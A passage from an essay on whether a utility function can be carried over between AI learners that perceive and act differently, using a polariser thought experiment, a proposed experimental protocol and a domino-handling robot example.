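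The fraction of light that gets through depends on the squared cosine of the angle between the polarisers (apart from a small constant), so an angle of 30 degrees lets through 0.75 whichever polariser is ahead. Reflections from the frames normally reveal each polariser's position in the image. If the experimenters masked them, the image would look the same whichever polariser was ahead. The learner that turns the polarisers separately could still tell the two cases apart, because turning the first polariser ten degrees clockwise would change the fraction to 0.59 in one case and 0.88 in the other. Turning both together would leave the fraction unchanged. A utility function that rewards having the first polariser ahead would then be clear to one learner and meaningless to the other, as Ada's was to Ben. With the reflections visible, both learners would have the information and could disagree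 only about how to divide it up.

The experimenters would have to train several copies of each learner and compare the difference between the two kinds of learner with the difference between copies of the same kind. They would also have to choose the form of the map between learners in advance and show that the same map fails on an untrained learner. They should then let the second learner act on the translated utility function and measure how much of the original utility it achieves, since a high score on its own training task would show little about the translation.

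They would also have to decide what counts as a different action. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (2022) uses the example of a robot that handles dominoes with an arm and a camera. Its individual motor commands don't make meaningful interventions, so it must learn skills, such as sequences of movements that set one variable. Two robots with quite different arms could both learn to knock over a chosen domino, and they would then have the same repertoire for anything that depends on dominoes.
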